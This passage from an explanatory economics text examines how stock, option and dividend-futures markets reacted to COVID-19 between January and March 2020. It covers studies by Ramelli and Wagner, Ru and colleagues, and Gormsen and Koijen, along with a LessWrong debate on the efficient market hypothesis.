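| 31 January | Fewer than 150 cases so far outside mainland China | 3,226 |
| 12 February | Media report 14,000 new cases in Hubei, Wuhan's province | 3,379 |
| 19 February | Record close | 3,386 |
| 21 February | An outbreak in northern Italy comes to light | 3,338 |
| 23 February (Sunday) | Italy locks down almost 50,000 people | closed |

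Investors probably learned more from the lockdown of 23 January than from the case numbers, because officials were acting as if the outbreak was much larger than reported. China had confirmed only 444 cases, yet it restricted the movement of about 57 million people. Two days later, on the first day of the Lunar New Year, the country's top political committee held an emergency meeting, which it had never done on that holiday.

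American shares reacted at first, with the S&P 500 losing 3 per cent between 23 and 31 January, but the index had regained all of that by 5 February. It fell only 0.2 per cent the day after Hubei reported an alarming jump in cases on 12 February. Most of the jump came from a change in how the province counted cases, so investors had some reason to discount it.

Other markets reacted more strongly, and some of them did not recover.

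| Closing level | 17 January | 31 January | 19 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (US) | 3,330 | 3,226 | 3,386 |
| STOXX 600 (Europe) | 425 | 411 | 434 |
| Shanghai Composite | 3,075 | 2,747 (3 February) | 2,975 |
| Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | 29,056 | 26,313 | 27,656 |
| Brent crude oil, per barrel | $65 | $58 | $59 |
| Ten-year US Treasury yield | 1.84% | 1.51% | 1.56% |

Shares in Shanghai fell almost 8 per cent on the day the exchange reopened after the Lunar New Year holiday. The price of copper fell by roughly a tenth in the second half of January, as China is by far the largest buyer. On 19 February oil was still 9 per cent cheaper than a month before and Treasury yields were still low, but American and European shares were at record highs.

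The moves in these markets are not necessarily inconsistent. Oil and copper depend heavily on Chinese demand, which had clearly dropped. Lower Treasury yields suggest that investors wanted safety or expected weaker growth, but they also support share prices. If the discount rate in the earlier example fell permanently from 5 to 4.72 per cent, matching the drop in the Treasury yield, the share's price would rise from 100 to about 106. The S&P 500 rose only 1.7 per cent over the same month. This would imply that something else lowered share prices by about 4 per cent, and fear of the virus may have been part of it. That estimate is probably too high, because few investors would have expected yields to stay low permanently.

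Option prices showed little sign of alarm. The VIX index uses them to measure how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next month. According to *Volatility markets underreacted to the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Cheng, 2020), the VIX closed at about 14 on 19 February, well below its long-run average of about 20. The VIX is an annual figure, so a reading of 14 implies a typical monthly move of about 4 per cent (14 divided by the square root of 12).

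Option prices therefore implied that a crash was very unlikely. A 30 per cent fall with probability p adds p × 30² to the expected squared move for the month, which was only about 4² = 16. So p could be at most 16/900, or just under 2 per cent, even if nothing else could have moved share prices that month. If option traders had seen a 10 per cent chance of such a fall, the VIX would have been above 30.

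Share prices fall when bad news arrives, which may be long before the damage itself, and by mid-February investors could expect to learn within weeks whether the virus was spreading outside China. The VIX covers only the next month, so it could have reflected the risk of a fall on that news, but not a crash that investors expected in the summer. Cheng argues that contracts on the future level of the VIX were too cheap, but only from late February. He compares their prices with forecasts based on the VIX's own history, and this comparison cannot show whether the VIX itself was too low on 19 February.

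### American companies with business in China

Ramelli and Wagner looked for signs of the virus in the differences between American companies. They divided early 2020 into three phases:

- Incubation, from 2 to 17 January, when news from Wuhan was still sparse.
- Outbreak, from 20 January to 21 February, which began when China confirmed that people were infecting one another.
- Fever, from 24 February to 20 March, which began after Italy's lockdown.

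They measured a company's exposure to China by counting how often its annual report mentioned buying from China or selling there. About 42 per cent of the companies did one or the other. They compared each company's return with the returns of others in its industry, allowing for size, profitability, valuation and how strongly the shares usually moved with the market.

In the Outbreak phase, a company with 13 more mentions of China than another (one standard deviation) returned 1.36 per cent less. Over the first two phases together, companies with any exposure to China returned 2.27 per cent less than comparable companies without it. The virus's true effect on exporters may have been larger, because on 15 January China signed a trade deal promising to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods, which should have helped exporters' shares.

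So investors were treating the virus as a problem for companies that traded with China, and there is little sign that they priced in an epidemic in the United States. Energy companies did badly in both early phases, in line with the price of oil. Consumer services, which include hotels and restaurants, performed about as well as the market until 21 February and then had the worst losses of any industry. Suppose investors had seen a 10 per cent chance of an American epidemic that would cost the average company 30 per cent of its value and a restaurant chain 60 per cent. The chain's shares should then have lagged the market by 3 per cent, slightly more than China-exposed companies lagged their peers.

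Managers and analysts started talking about the virus at about the same time. Ramelli and Wagner searched transcripts of companies' calls with investors and found that United Airlines was the first American company to discuss it, on 22 January. Google searches for "coronavirus" rose after 20 January, peaked at the end of the month and then fell back, so public interest was fading while the S&P 500 climbed to its record.

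In a draft dated 13 March 2020, Wagner and Ramelli wrote that sophisticated investors appeared to have begun pricing in the virus in early January, before managers or analysts paid attention to it. The abstract of their published paper leaves this out, though the paper still reports a small but statistically significant loss for China-exposed companies in the Incubation phase, after adjusting for market-wide movements. Dropping the claim from the abstract was sensible, because the estimate shows which shares lagged but not who sold them or why. Other news about China could have had the same effect in a period of less than three weeks.

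Ramelli and Wagner also warn against reading too much into the timing of price changes. An event study needs one clearly dated piece of news, but COVID-19 produced a stream of news. When a price moves on a given day, nobody can tell whether investors are responding to that day's news, catching up with older news or correcting an earlier overreaction. The S&P 500's 1 per cent fall on 21 February, for example, could have been a prompt response to Italy's outbreak or a late response to Wuhan's.

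### Countries that had been through SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a virus closely related to the one that causes COVID-19, spread from southern China to 28 other countries and territories in 2002 and 2003. It infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 of them. If experience matters, people in those places should have reacted to COVID-19 sooner.

Ru and his co-authors tested this with Google searches from 20 to 31 January 2020 in 178 countries and territories, excluding mainland China. Google scores each country's interest in a search term from 0 to 100. The average score for "coronavirus" was 9, but places where SARS had killed people scored 19 points higher than otherwise similar places. They also scored 14 points higher for "SARS", for which the average score was under 3.

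Many of these places are close to China, so people there may have had more reason to worry. The comparison adjusts for the size of each economy and population, the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases, China's share of the country's trade, and the continent. Leaving out Asia reduces the gap for "coronavirus" only from 19 points to 15. But SARS had killed people in only ten of the 178 places, and only a few of those were outside Asia, so one or two countries could strongly affect that result.

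Governments in the same places also acted faster once the virus reached them. Each time confirmed cases grew about 2.7-fold, the chance that a government would close all schools on a given day rose by a factor of 1.8 in countries without SARS deaths and, the estimates imply, by a factor of 3.8 in countries with SARS deaths.

The Bank of Finland published this version of the study, which covers searches and government action. The first draft, *What Do We Learn from SARS-CoV-1 to SARS-CoV-2* (2020), was about share prices. It found that stock markets in countries hit by SARS reacted faster and more strongly in late January than those elsewhere, and that the gap lasted until the outbreaks in South Korea and Italy a month later. It described the calm elsewhere as underreaction. In the final version, published in *Management Science* in 2021, Ru and colleagues report that early interest in the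 virus was associated with deeper falls in share prices in the countries with SARS experience.

The results for searches are good evidence that experience affects attention. They fit better with disaster myopia than with the view that investors learn rationally from all public evidence, because anyone in the world could have read about SARS in 2020.

The stock market results are harder to interpret. The Hang Seng fell by 9 per cent in the second half of January and the S&P 500 by 3, but Hong Kong's companies had much more to lose from a slump in China, so both falls could have been right. A fund manager in London can also own shares in Hong Kong, Toronto and São Paulo, so prices in those markets don't necessarily reflect local investors' views. Researchers at RMIT, a university in Melbourne, found that stock markets in countries that had experienced SARS were less closely tied to swings in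 global markets during the pandemic. That is consistent with investors there forming their own view of the danger, but it doesn't show that they formed it sooner.

*Covid-19 and SARS* (2020), a short analysis from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compared how share prices responded to the two epidemics. It removed from each country's share returns the part that movements in a world index could explain. On this measure, Chinese shares had fallen by more than 5 per cent ten trading days after news of the COVID-19 outbreak, a loss that took about 20 trading days during SARS. BIS suggests that the Chinese government's forceful response in 2020 alerted investors sooner. In 2020 Chinese shares then began to recover relative to the world index, whereas in 2003 they had kept falling.

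Shares in other emerging Asian markets also fell further at first than they had during SARS. Latin American markets did not weaken until early February, perhaps because of low commodity prices. For the first 25 trading days, American and Japanese shares followed roughly the same course as in 2003, and euro-area shares did slightly better than in 2003.

Investors in rich countries therefore seem to have priced COVID-19 much as they had priced SARS. But the method removes anything that moves all markets together, so it would not detect fear of the virus if that fear lowered share prices equally everywhere. SARS is also a poor comparison, since it spread while the world economy was weak and the Iraq war was starting. Money Management's *How did major markets perform during SARS?* reports that the S&P 500 fell 6.2 per cent and London's FTSE 100 7.6 per cent during that epidemic, while Japan's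 Nikkei fell only 3.7 per cent. Western markets fell more than Japan's, which suggests that much of the fall had nothing to do with the disease.

Even a repeat of SARS should have cost companies more in 2020 than the original outbreak did. Binay Chandgothia, a portfolio manager quoted in Money Management, pointed out that China's share of the world economy had since grown from 4 per cent to more than 16 per cent, and that supply chains had become much more complex.

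### How far shares should have fallen by 19 February

The fair price of shares depended on how likely a pandemic was and how much it would cost shareholders. The table shows how likely a pandemic had to be to justify a 5 or 10 per cent fall in share prices. In the "risk-averse" columns, a dollar in the disaster counts double, as in the first section.

| Loss in share values if there is a pandemic | Chance needed for a 5% fall | Same, risk-averse | Chance needed for a 10% fall | Same, risk-averse |
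|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% | 14% | 50% | 33% |
| 30% | 17% | 9% | 33% | 20% |
| 40% | 13% | 7% | 25% | 14% |

An investor who expected a pandemic to cut share prices by 30 per cent needed to give it only a 9 to 17 per cent chance to justify a 5 per cent fall. A fall of that size from its level on 17 January would have taken the S&P 500 to 3,163. The index stood at 3,386 on 19 February, so other news would have had to raise it by about 7 per cent in a month to offset the fall. The drop in interest rates could account for most of that rise, but only on the generous assumption that the drop was permanent. Offsetting a 10 per cent fall would have taken a 13 per cent rise, which is hard to believe, but a fall of 2 or 3 per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

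Defenders of the market think the chance of a pandemic was low, because health authorities had contained SARS, and later MERS (another coronavirus disease) and Ebola. On 31 January only 25 of the 178 places in the study by Ru and colleagues had confirmed cases, and none had more than 19. As late as 20 February, Italy had about four known cases. It was reasonable to expect that East Asia would suppress this virus too, and that other countries would detect infected travellers at their airports.

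Three contained outbreaks are a short record, though. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to outbreaks instead of years, puts the chance that the next containment fails at (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20 per cent. If a pandemic would cost shareholders 30 per cent, that justifies a fall of 6 per cent. An investor who also counted the swine flu of 2009, which spread worldwide but was mild, would get 2/6, or 33 per cent. An investor who could list ten dangerous outbreaks that had all died out would get 1/12, or about 8 per cent, which justifies a fall of only 2.5 per cent. So the containment defence works only if investors had a long list of outbreaks in mind, rather than just the three famous ones.

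Critics add that investors had more evidence than the record of past outbreaks. They knew that the virus passed between people, that it had already reached other continents, and that China considered it dangerous enough to shut down a region with nearly as many people as Italy. These facts made COVID-19 look harder to contain than a typical outbreak. Low case numbers abroad made it look easier to contain, but their reliability depended on the quality of testing.

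The likely loss was just as uncertain. American shares had risen as the influenza of 1918 neared its peak. Losing a whole year of dividends should lower share prices by less than 5 per cent. An investor who relied on that history could have been certain of a pandemic and still seen no reason for a 10 per cent fall. No Western government had ever closed most of its economy to stop a disease, but from 23 January China was showing that a government could.

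A columnist for Morningstar, an investment research firm, had friends who maintained that, by mid-February, informed people understood that rich countries would order lockdowns and that these would wreck the economy. The columnist mocked such critics by suggesting that none of those informed people owned shares. The objection is serious because a few large investors who were confident of a crash could have lowered prices by selling.

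But people who saw the danger may have had reasons not to act on it. Selling shares at a profit can mean paying tax at once. A fund manager who sells too early may lose clients before prices fall. And an investor who put the chance of a crash at 15 per cent would still have thought that selling would probably turn out to be a mistake.

The level of the share index is easier to justify than the price of options. A sensible investor could have wanted to mark shares down by 2 or 3 per cent, and it cannot be ruled out that the market did so. A VIX of 14 is harder to reconcile with reasonable beliefs. It is consistent with at most a 2 per cent chance of a 30 per cent fall within the month, or at most a 7 per cent chance of a 15 per cent fall. Both limits assume that nothing else could have moved prices, so option traders probably thought the chances were much smaller.

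### The dispute on LessWrong

Some of the liveliest debate about these weeks took place on LessWrong, a forum whose members try to improve their reasoning and often bet on their beliefs. Many had long accepted the efficient market hypothesis, but one member, the computer engineer Wei Dai, said that for him the episode had put "a final nail in the coffin" of it.

Around 10 February, Wei Dai bought put options on the S&P 500, which gain value when the index falls. His expired on 17 April and would be worthless unless the index was below 3,000 that day, more than 10 per cent under its level when he bought. He thought investors might be taking too much comfort from share prices in 1918, when wartime censors played down the influenza and workers kept going to the factories. The market kept rising at first, and at one point his options had lost 40 per cent of their value. After the market fell,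 they reached eight times what he had paid.

Wei Dai concluded from this that investors had put the chance of things getting so bad at less than one in eight. The logic is sound, because an option with a 20 per cent chance of being worth eight times its price is worth at least 1.6 times its price today, and buyers should bid it up until the gap closes. Investors usually pay extra for insurance against a crash, so their estimate was probably lower still. But one in eight is only an upper limit on what investors believed, and it doesn't show that they were wrong. If the true chance was 10 per cent, the option was fairly priced and Wei Dai was lucky.

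In *The EMH Aten't Dead*, Richard Meadows (2020) suggested that the market had responded correctly to the information available, and that the people who sold early were judging their decision by its outcome. Like Fama on bubbles, he argued that people who correctly predict a crash get much more attention than those who predict one wrongly. To accept that somebody can beat the market, he wanted to see either great wealth or a complete record of returns over many years. He conceded that the efficient market hypothesis is close to unfalsifiable, because its defenders can explain almost any counterexample, but he still considered it a reliable guide for ordinary investors.

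The two sides disagreed about when the market had reacted. The blogger Scott Alexander had written that shares did not really start to plummet until mid-March. Meadows replied that they were already falling in the last week of February, with headlines blaming the coronavirus, and that the market had therefore reacted faster than almost everyone on the forum. Alexander answered that the February fall suggested only a mild inconvenience to the economy.

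One commenter on Meadows's post found a weakness in his standard of proof. If a market were perfectly efficient except for one crash every 50 years, which clever people could predict a month ahead, it would be inefficient, but nobody would live long enough to prove it with a record of returns. Requiring repeated success will therefore always favour the efficient market hypothesis when investors face a shock only once in a lifetime.

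Another commenter credited Wei Dai with similar gains on cryptocurrency and internet domain names. Wei Dai also reported that he held on to the virus bet too long and lost about 80 per cent of his paper profits, though he still made about ten times his stake. A commenter on *Zoom Technologies, Inc. vs. the Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, a later post on the forum, complained that people who had publicised the winning bet did not mention these losses. The commenter added that anyone who followed the confident advice of late March to bet on further falls would have lost heavily. Wei Dai attributed part of his gain to luck and accepted that others should discount his evidence, because they were hearing about his bet only after it had paid off.

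Other members doubted that the forum had given much of a warning. One of them, answering *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*, pointed out that Wei Dai had commented in a general discussion thread and had written only that it was "maybe" not too late to bet against the market. This member read the forum regularly and had missed the comment. A clearer warning came from *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has many of the same readers. Its author later noted that this was the only time he had asked people to take an impending disaster very seriously. That makes the warning more impressive than one from somebody who predicts disasters every year. But most people learned of it, as they did of Wei Dai's bet, only after the outcome was known.

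Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a longtime defender of the efficient market hypothesis, took a narrower view than Wei Dai. According to Econlib, by mid-March he had begun to wonder whether markets are efficient in ordinary times but respond badly to certain unusual kinds of event. The evidence from January and February is compatible with this. Investors knew the risks of depending on China well after two years of trade disputes, and they quickly marked down companies that did. They showed little sign of pricing in an epidemic at home, a risk few of them had ever had to value.

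Wei Dai's explanation of why he saw the danger early resembles what Ru and his co-authors found in the search data. Dai's father was born in Wuhan, and Dai had visited the city several times. He suspected that the outbreak did not seem real to most Americans until it reached Italy.

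## The crash of February and March 2020 and what dividend futures showed

American shares barely fell during seven weeks of news about the virus, then lost a third of their value in the next five. The S&P 500 dropped from a record 3,386 on 19 February 2020 to 2,237 on 23 March, and passed its old record on 18 August. The index alone cannot show whether investors expected companies to earn less or had become more afraid of risk, but in 2020 economists could partly separate the two using dividend futures, contracts that pay the dividends of a stock index in a named year.

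### From the first falls to the new record

| Date in 2020 | News | S&P 500 close | Below the February record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | First trading day after Italy's lockdown | 3,226 | 5% |
| 28 February | End of the first week of heavy selling | 2,954 | 13% |
| 11 March | In the evening, the US announces limits on travel from Europe | 2,741 | 19% |
| 12 March | First trading day after the travel announcement | 2,481 | 27% |
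| 13 March | US declares a national emergency | 2,711 | 20% |
| 16 March | First trading day after the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates almost to zero | 2,386 | 30% |
| 23 March | Federal Reserve promises to support lending to companies | 2,237 | 34% |
| 24 March | Congress reported close to passing a stimulus bill | 2,447 | 28% |
| 8 June | | 3,232 | 5% |
| 18 August | | 3,390 | new record |

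Policy news moved prices in both directions. Shares fell 12 per cent on 16 March even though the Federal Reserve had just cut interest rates, perhaps because investors took the emergency cut as a sign of how bad things were. Shares rose more than 9 per cent on 24 March after two announcements within two days, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the Federal Reserve and how much to Congress.

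Shares fell even further relative to safe assets. Gormsen and Koijen (2020), in *Coronavirus*, report that yields on 30-year US government bonds dropped by almost a percentage point, which raised their price by about 30 per cent. Measured against those bonds, shares had lost almost 60 per cent at the market's low. Lower interest rates should have supported share prices, so whatever pushed shares down was stronger than the fall in the index suggests.

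### What a dividend future is worth

The buyer of a dividend future agrees on a price today, pays it when the contract ends, and receives the dividends that the companies in the index paid during the named year. Because no money changes hands at the start, the ordinary interest rate drops out of the price, which leaves

F = E/(1 + θ)

F is the price of the future and E is the expected dividend in that year. θ is the total risk premium until then, so a premium of 5 per cent a year makes θ about 10 per cent for a contract two years ahead.

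A lower price can therefore mean a lower expected dividend, a higher premium or both. If 0 marks the values before the news and 1 the values after it,

F₁/F₀ = (E₁/E₀) × (1 + θ₀)/(1 + θ₁)

If the premium rose or stayed the same, the last fraction is at most 1, so the expected dividend fell by no more, in percentage terms, than the price of the future. Gormsen and Koijen call this a lower bound on the change in expected dividends.

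Suppose investors expect a dividend of 66 in two years and the premium θ is 10 per cent, so the future costs 60. The price then falls by 18 per cent, to 49.2. The expected dividend implied by the new price depends on how the premium changed.

| Two-year premium after the news | Implied expected dividend | Change from 66 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.7 | −22% |
| 10% (unchanged) | 54.1 | −18% |
| 20% | 59.0 | −11% |
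| 34% | 66 | none |

The expected dividend fell by more than the price only in the first row, where investors became less afraid of risk. A pandemic is unlikely to have that effect, so the assumption behind the bound is fairly safe. The bound also requires no estimate from past data, which is a great advantage with a new kind of shock.

The bound is relative to what investors had previously expected, not to current dividends. If they had expected dividends to grow 6 per cent a year, or about 12 per cent over two years, an 18 per cent downward revision would leave the expected dividend about 8 per cent below the current level.

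Dividends can also fall when profits do not, because a government can forbid a profitable company to pay them. Gormsen and Koijen mention rumours that Congress would ban dividends until September 2020 at firms that took public money. The European Central Bank asked banks at the end of March to stop paying dividends. Part of the fall in these futures may therefore reflect political decisions about payouts.

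### When growth expectations fell

Gormsen and Koijen used daily prices of futures on the S&P 500 and the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area. The contracts all expire in December, so they interpolated between them to get prices for exactly one year ahead, two years ahead and so on.

Expectations hardly changed after the lockdown of Wuhan on 23 January. They began to fall after Italy's lockdown a month later, and dropped sharply after the American travel restrictions and again after the declaration of a national emergency. Share prices moved in the same order, but the sizes of the falls differed greatly. By 5 March the S&P 500 was 11 per cent below its record, while futures on the next two years' dividends had lost only a few per cent since the start of January. On 11 March, with the index down 19 per cent, the two economists' forecast of American dividend growth had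 fallen by less than 5 percentage points. By 20 March, American dividend futures were down more than 30 per cent and European ones more than 40 per cent, with the largest losses on dividends two years ahead.

Gormsen and Koijen revised their paper several times during the crisis, and their estimates changed with both the market and the method. The table combines figures from their column of March 2020, the June version of the paper and the draft of 3 August. Each figure is a change from expectations in January.

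| Date of prices | Bound on dividends two years ahead, US | Same, Europe | Forecast of dividend growth over the next year, US | Same, Europe | Forecast of GDP growth over the next year, US | Same, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | −43% | −50% | −28% | −25% | −2.6% | −2.6% |
| 8 June | −18% | −25% | −9% | −14% | −2.0% | −3.1% |
| 20 July | −17% | −28% | −8% | −14% | −2% | −3% |

The March bounds are the lowest points two to three years ahead and start from 15 January, while the later bounds start from 1 January.

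The dividend forecasts come from a simple equation. Gormsen and Koijen first calculated what they call the equity yield:

equity yield = ½ × ln(latest yearly dividend ÷ price of the two-year future)

They then used data from 2006 to 2017 to estimate how dividend growth over the following year varied with the yield. In the June version, each additional percentage point of yield went with dividend growth 0.95 points lower. An 18 per cent fall in the future raises the yield by ½ × ln(1/0.82), or 9.9 points, and multiplying by 0.95 gives the forecast of −9 per cent.

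So the forecast is the two-year future's price, rescaled using a relationship estimated from a short history. The June estimate uses 98 quarterly observations, but from only two indices over twelve years that included one worldwide recession. Adding Japan in the August draft changed the 0.95 to 0.82. That change explains why the European forecast stayed at −14 per cent between June and July, although the bound worsened from −25 to −28 per cent. The June equation would have given a July forecast of about −16 per cent.

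The GDP forecasts are even more sensitive to the method. In the later drafts, Gormsen and Koijen multiplied the dividend forecast by 0.22, because American dividends had moved roughly four or five times as much as GDP when dividend growth was below average. The March figures imply a multiplier of only about 0.09. The table therefore makes it look as if American growth expectations barely improved between March and July, when they recovered strongly. The August draft, which measures the forecasts consistently, has growth expectations at the end of March down by close to 6 per cent in the United States and almost 8 per cent in Europe. Gormsen and Koijen warn that the old relationship between prices and growth might not hold in unusual times. A recession in which governments closed restaurants and theatres could well have affected GDP and large companies' dividends in different proportions from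 earlier recessions.

The bound is more credible because it was roughly accurate in the previous crisis. Between the end of July and the end of November 2008, the bound on American dividends two years ahead fell by between 25 and 30 per cent. Actual dividends two years later were about 30 per cent below their earlier trend. This shows that the futures still carried information about later dividends in the middle of a panic, though one success does not prove much, especially since the bound should be too pessimistic on average if fear had raised the premium.

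Thin trading probably did not distort the European prices in 2020. Traders exchanged up to 100,000 Euro Stoxx contracts a day during the crash, compared with an average of about 20,000 in 2019. The gap between buying and selling prices for the 2021 contract averaged only 0.27 per cent in the middle of the day. Gormsen and Koijen give no such figures for the American contracts, where the slow start was most noticeable, so thinner trading may explain some of the delay there.

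### A short loss or a lasting one

A pandemic that closes businesses for a year can at first reduce dividends as much as one that ruins them. Dividend futures for different years help show which outcome investors expect. If they expect a short slump, futures for the next two years should fall much more than those for the seventh, whereas if they expect lasting damage, all of them should fall about equally.

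On 18 March the bound was lowest two to three years ahead and substantially higher for the fourth to tenth years, which suggests that investors expected companies to catch up. In June the European curve still rose from the first year to the seventh, but the American one was nearly flat, at about −18 per cent from the second year to the seventh.

A flat curve can result from a higher risk premium as well as from permanent damage, because the premium builds up over time. Suppose investors expect dividends to be 13 per cent lower in the second year and back to normal by the seventh, and they demand an extra 3 per cent a year for bearing the risk. The two-year future falls to 0.87/1.03² = 0.82 of its old price, and the seven-year future to 1/1.03⁷ = 0.81. Both are down by nearly a fifth, although investors expect a full recovery. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that investors expected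 no catching up, but an upward-sloping curve, as in Europe, is good evidence that they expected some.

The futures also show that the loss of near-term dividends could explain only a limited part of the crash. According to Gormsen and Koijen, the next ten years of dividends make up only about 20 per cent of the stock market's value. If companies had paid no dividends for a decade and then returned to normal, and the discount rate had not changed, shares should have lost about a fifth of their value.

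At the index's record of 3,386, the dividends from those ten years were worth about 680 points. Even if they had all lost 40 per cent of their value by 23 March, that would account for 270 of the 1,149 points that the index had lost. The other three quarters of the crash came from dividends more than ten years away, whose value must have fallen by about a third. Either investors expected the virus to make companies a third less profitable in the 2030s and after, or they were discounting those dividends at a higher rate.

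Gormsen and Koijen think the second explanation is much more likely. The pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 each lasted about two years or less, and in 2020 people hoped for a vaccine within a year or two. Bankruptcies and damaged banks could hurt the economy for longer, but it is hard to see why they would hurt dividends in 2035 more than those in 2021.

In the rebound between 20 and 26 March, share prices rose strongly while futures on the nearest dividends slipped a little further. News of government support thus raised the value of distant dividends without improving the outlook for the next year or two. On 20 July the S&P 500 was 135 points below its February peak, and the next ten years of dividends accounted for 112 points of that loss. Dividends more than ten years away accounted for only the remaining 23, so they were worth almost as much as before the pandemic.

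Investors could still have been worried even though distant dividends were worth the same as in February. Interest rates had fallen a lot since then, which should have made those dividends more valuable. If investors expected the same long-run dividends as before, they must have demanded a higher risk premium, which cancelled out the effect of lower rates. The prices are equally consistent with investors expecting somewhat lower dividends and demanding no extra premium.

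### What moved the discount rate

Analysts' forecasts of company earnings offer another way to separate earnings from risk. Landier and Thesmar (2020), in *Earnings Expectations during the COVID-19 Crisis*, calculated the discount rate that reconciled these forecasts with share prices. Analysts gradually cut their forecasts of 2020 earnings by 16 per cent, and their forecasts for later years by much less. The implied discount rate rose from 8.5 per cent in mid-February to 11 per cent at the end of March, then returned to its starting level by mid-May.

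A rise of that size can produce a crash without any change in earnings. A share that pays a dividend of 5 next year, growing 3.5 per cent a year for ever, is worth 5/(0.085 − 0.035) = 100 at a discount rate of 8.5 per cent. At 11 per cent it is worth 67. But the price falls this far only if investors expect the higher rate to last. If they demanded 11 per cent for one year and 8.5 per cent from then on, the price would fall by only about 2 per cent.

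Landier and Thesmar also break down the change in the discount rate between February and May. The premium for business risk rose by half a percentage point. Higher debt relative to company value, which makes shares riskier, added another half point. The risk-free interest rate fell by one point, which cancelled out both increases. By mid-May, then, investors were demanding a higher premium, as Gormsen and Koijen found for June and July, but the total discount rate was back to normal. The S&P 500 was still about 15 per cent below its record, which by this reckoning was due to lower earnings forecasts. A 16 per cent cut in a single year's earnings would lower the share price by only about 1 per cent, so most of the effect had to come from the smaller cuts to later years.

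The weakness of this method is that every error in the forecasts becomes an error in the estimated discount rate. Analysts revised their forecasts gradually, while share prices changed by the hour. If investors had already become more pessimistic than the published forecasts, their pessimism would appear in the calculation as a higher discount rate.

A survey of the fund manager Vanguard's clients gives some idea of what investors actually believed. Vanguard ran it with the economists Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel in mid-February, near the market's peak, again in mid-March, when prices had fallen by more than 20 per cent, and in mid-April, during the recovery. By March the average respondent was more pessimistic about the economy and share prices over the next year, and thought a further crash more likely. Expectations for the next ten years hardly changed.

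The stable long-run expectations support Gormsen and Koijen's assumption that investors did not foresee permanently lower dividends. The short-run answers are harder to reconcile with the idea that prices fell because investors demanded a higher return, since those investors should then have expected higher returns afterwards. Vanguard's *Investor expectations* (2021) points out that a rational investor would expect more from shares after a large fall, but the respondents' expectations followed recent prices down and up.

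One way to reconcile these results is that larger investors set prices during the crash, while Vanguard's clients, mostly ordinary savers, had little influence. Another is that many investors sold because they expected prices to fall further in the next few months, even though they still expected shares to do well in the long run. Such selling would raise the measured discount rate, but it would reflect fear of losing money soon more than a demand for higher returns. The survey makes the second explanation more plausible, though it cannot show who was selling at the bottom.

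News about the disease also moved prices. Laura Alfaro and co-authors fitted an epidemic curve to reported cases and re-estimated it every day to measure how much each day's figures changed the forecast. When the predicted number of infections doubled, the American market typically lost between 4 and 11 per cent the next day. This helps to explain why share prices rose in April, since prices responded to whether the epidemic was growing faster or more slowly than investors had expected. The result is still compatible with changes in risk appetite, because bad news about infections could have frightened investors as well as lowered their economic forecasts.

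In *What Explains the COVID-19 Stock Market?*, Cox, Greenwald and Ludvigson (2020) estimated a model of share prices. They attributed the swings of the first weeks mainly to "wild fluctuations" in the price investors put on risk, which they traced to risk aversion or sentiment. They found that the Federal Reserve contributed by announcing several trillion dollars in loans. By 31 July it had lent only a tiny fraction of the credit it had offered in early April, and they concluded that market movements reflected "sentiment" more than "substance".

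The small amount of lending is poor evidence for that conclusion. A promise to lend can prevent a panic without anybody borrowing, just as deposit insurance can stop a bank run without paying out. If companies could sell bonds to private investors again because the central bank was backing the market, the promise improved their chances of survival. The estimated price of risk is better evidence, but a model that divides price changes between fundamentals and sentiment depends on its assumptions about both.

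The June version of Gormsen and Koijen's paper included a model in which the same fear has a more concrete cause, the risk of a financial crisis. In the model, social distancing lowers dividends during the pandemic, and they recover afterwards unless the slump has set off a financial crisis. The paper uses the prices of two-year futures to estimate the expected cost of social distancing. It attributes the part of the stock market's fall that this cost and bond yields can't explain to fear of a financial crisis. By this measure, concern about a crisis rose by about 20 per cent in the two weeks from mid-February, when the expected cost of social distancing was still low. The estimated probability of a crisis eventually rose by 55 per cent, and in June it was still about 10 per cent above its February level.

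These are relative changes, so a probability of 4 per cent would have risen to about 6. The model cannot be used to estimate the initial probability. It also treats anything that near-term dividends and interest rates don't explain, including panic, as fear of a financial crisis. The August draft no longer contains the model.

### Whether prices fell too far

An investor who bought the S&P 500 on 23 March made about 50 per cent in five months. Companies in the index paid almost the same dividends per share in 2020 as in 2019, so the futures prices of March turned out to be far too low. Both facts suggest that investors overreacted, but judging the March prices by the later rebound involves the same hindsight problem as judging earlier prices by a crash.

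Suppose investors on 23 March saw equal chances that the index would be back at 3,386 in a year or would drop to 1,500, for example because the banking system had failed. The average of the two is 2,443, only 9 per cent above that day's price of 2,237. That is a normal return for such a risky investment, perhaps even a low one. The recovery that followed was the better of the two outcomes. If investors had given it a 75 per cent chance, the average would have been 2,915 and the expected return 30 per cent, which is harder to justify without an extraordinary dislike of risk.

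Stock prices at the bottom of the crash were defensible if an investor thought a financial collapse was about as likely as a full recovery. The dividend futures curve suggests this was too pessimistic, because it already implied that dividends would partly recover after two or three years. But the curve cannot rule out even odds of a collapse, because a futures price averages over good and bad outcomes.

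Some of the selling probably had little to do with forecasts. Gormsen and Koijen note that even the market for US government bonds came under severe stress in March, with large swings in yields. Investors who sell the safest asset usually need cash, as many sellers did in London in the last week of July 1914. In 2020 the exchanges stayed open and the Federal Reserve bought government bonds on a huge scale, so prices recorded both the distress and its end. Forced sales can explain why shares were especially cheap around 20 March, but not why they fell 13 per cent between 19 and 28 February, before that stress had developed.

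### The speed of the crash and the calm before it

The first week of the crash gives some evidence of what investors had believed beforehand. Suppose a pandemic would cut share values by 30 per cent, and investors gave it a 10 per cent chance on 19 February. The index level of 2,954 on 28 February then implies that they had raised that chance to about 51 per cent. That change was rational only if the news of those days was nine or ten times as likely with a pandemic coming as without one. The outbreaks in Italy, South Korea and Iran could easily have been evidence that strong, because they showed the virus spreading undetected in several countries at once.

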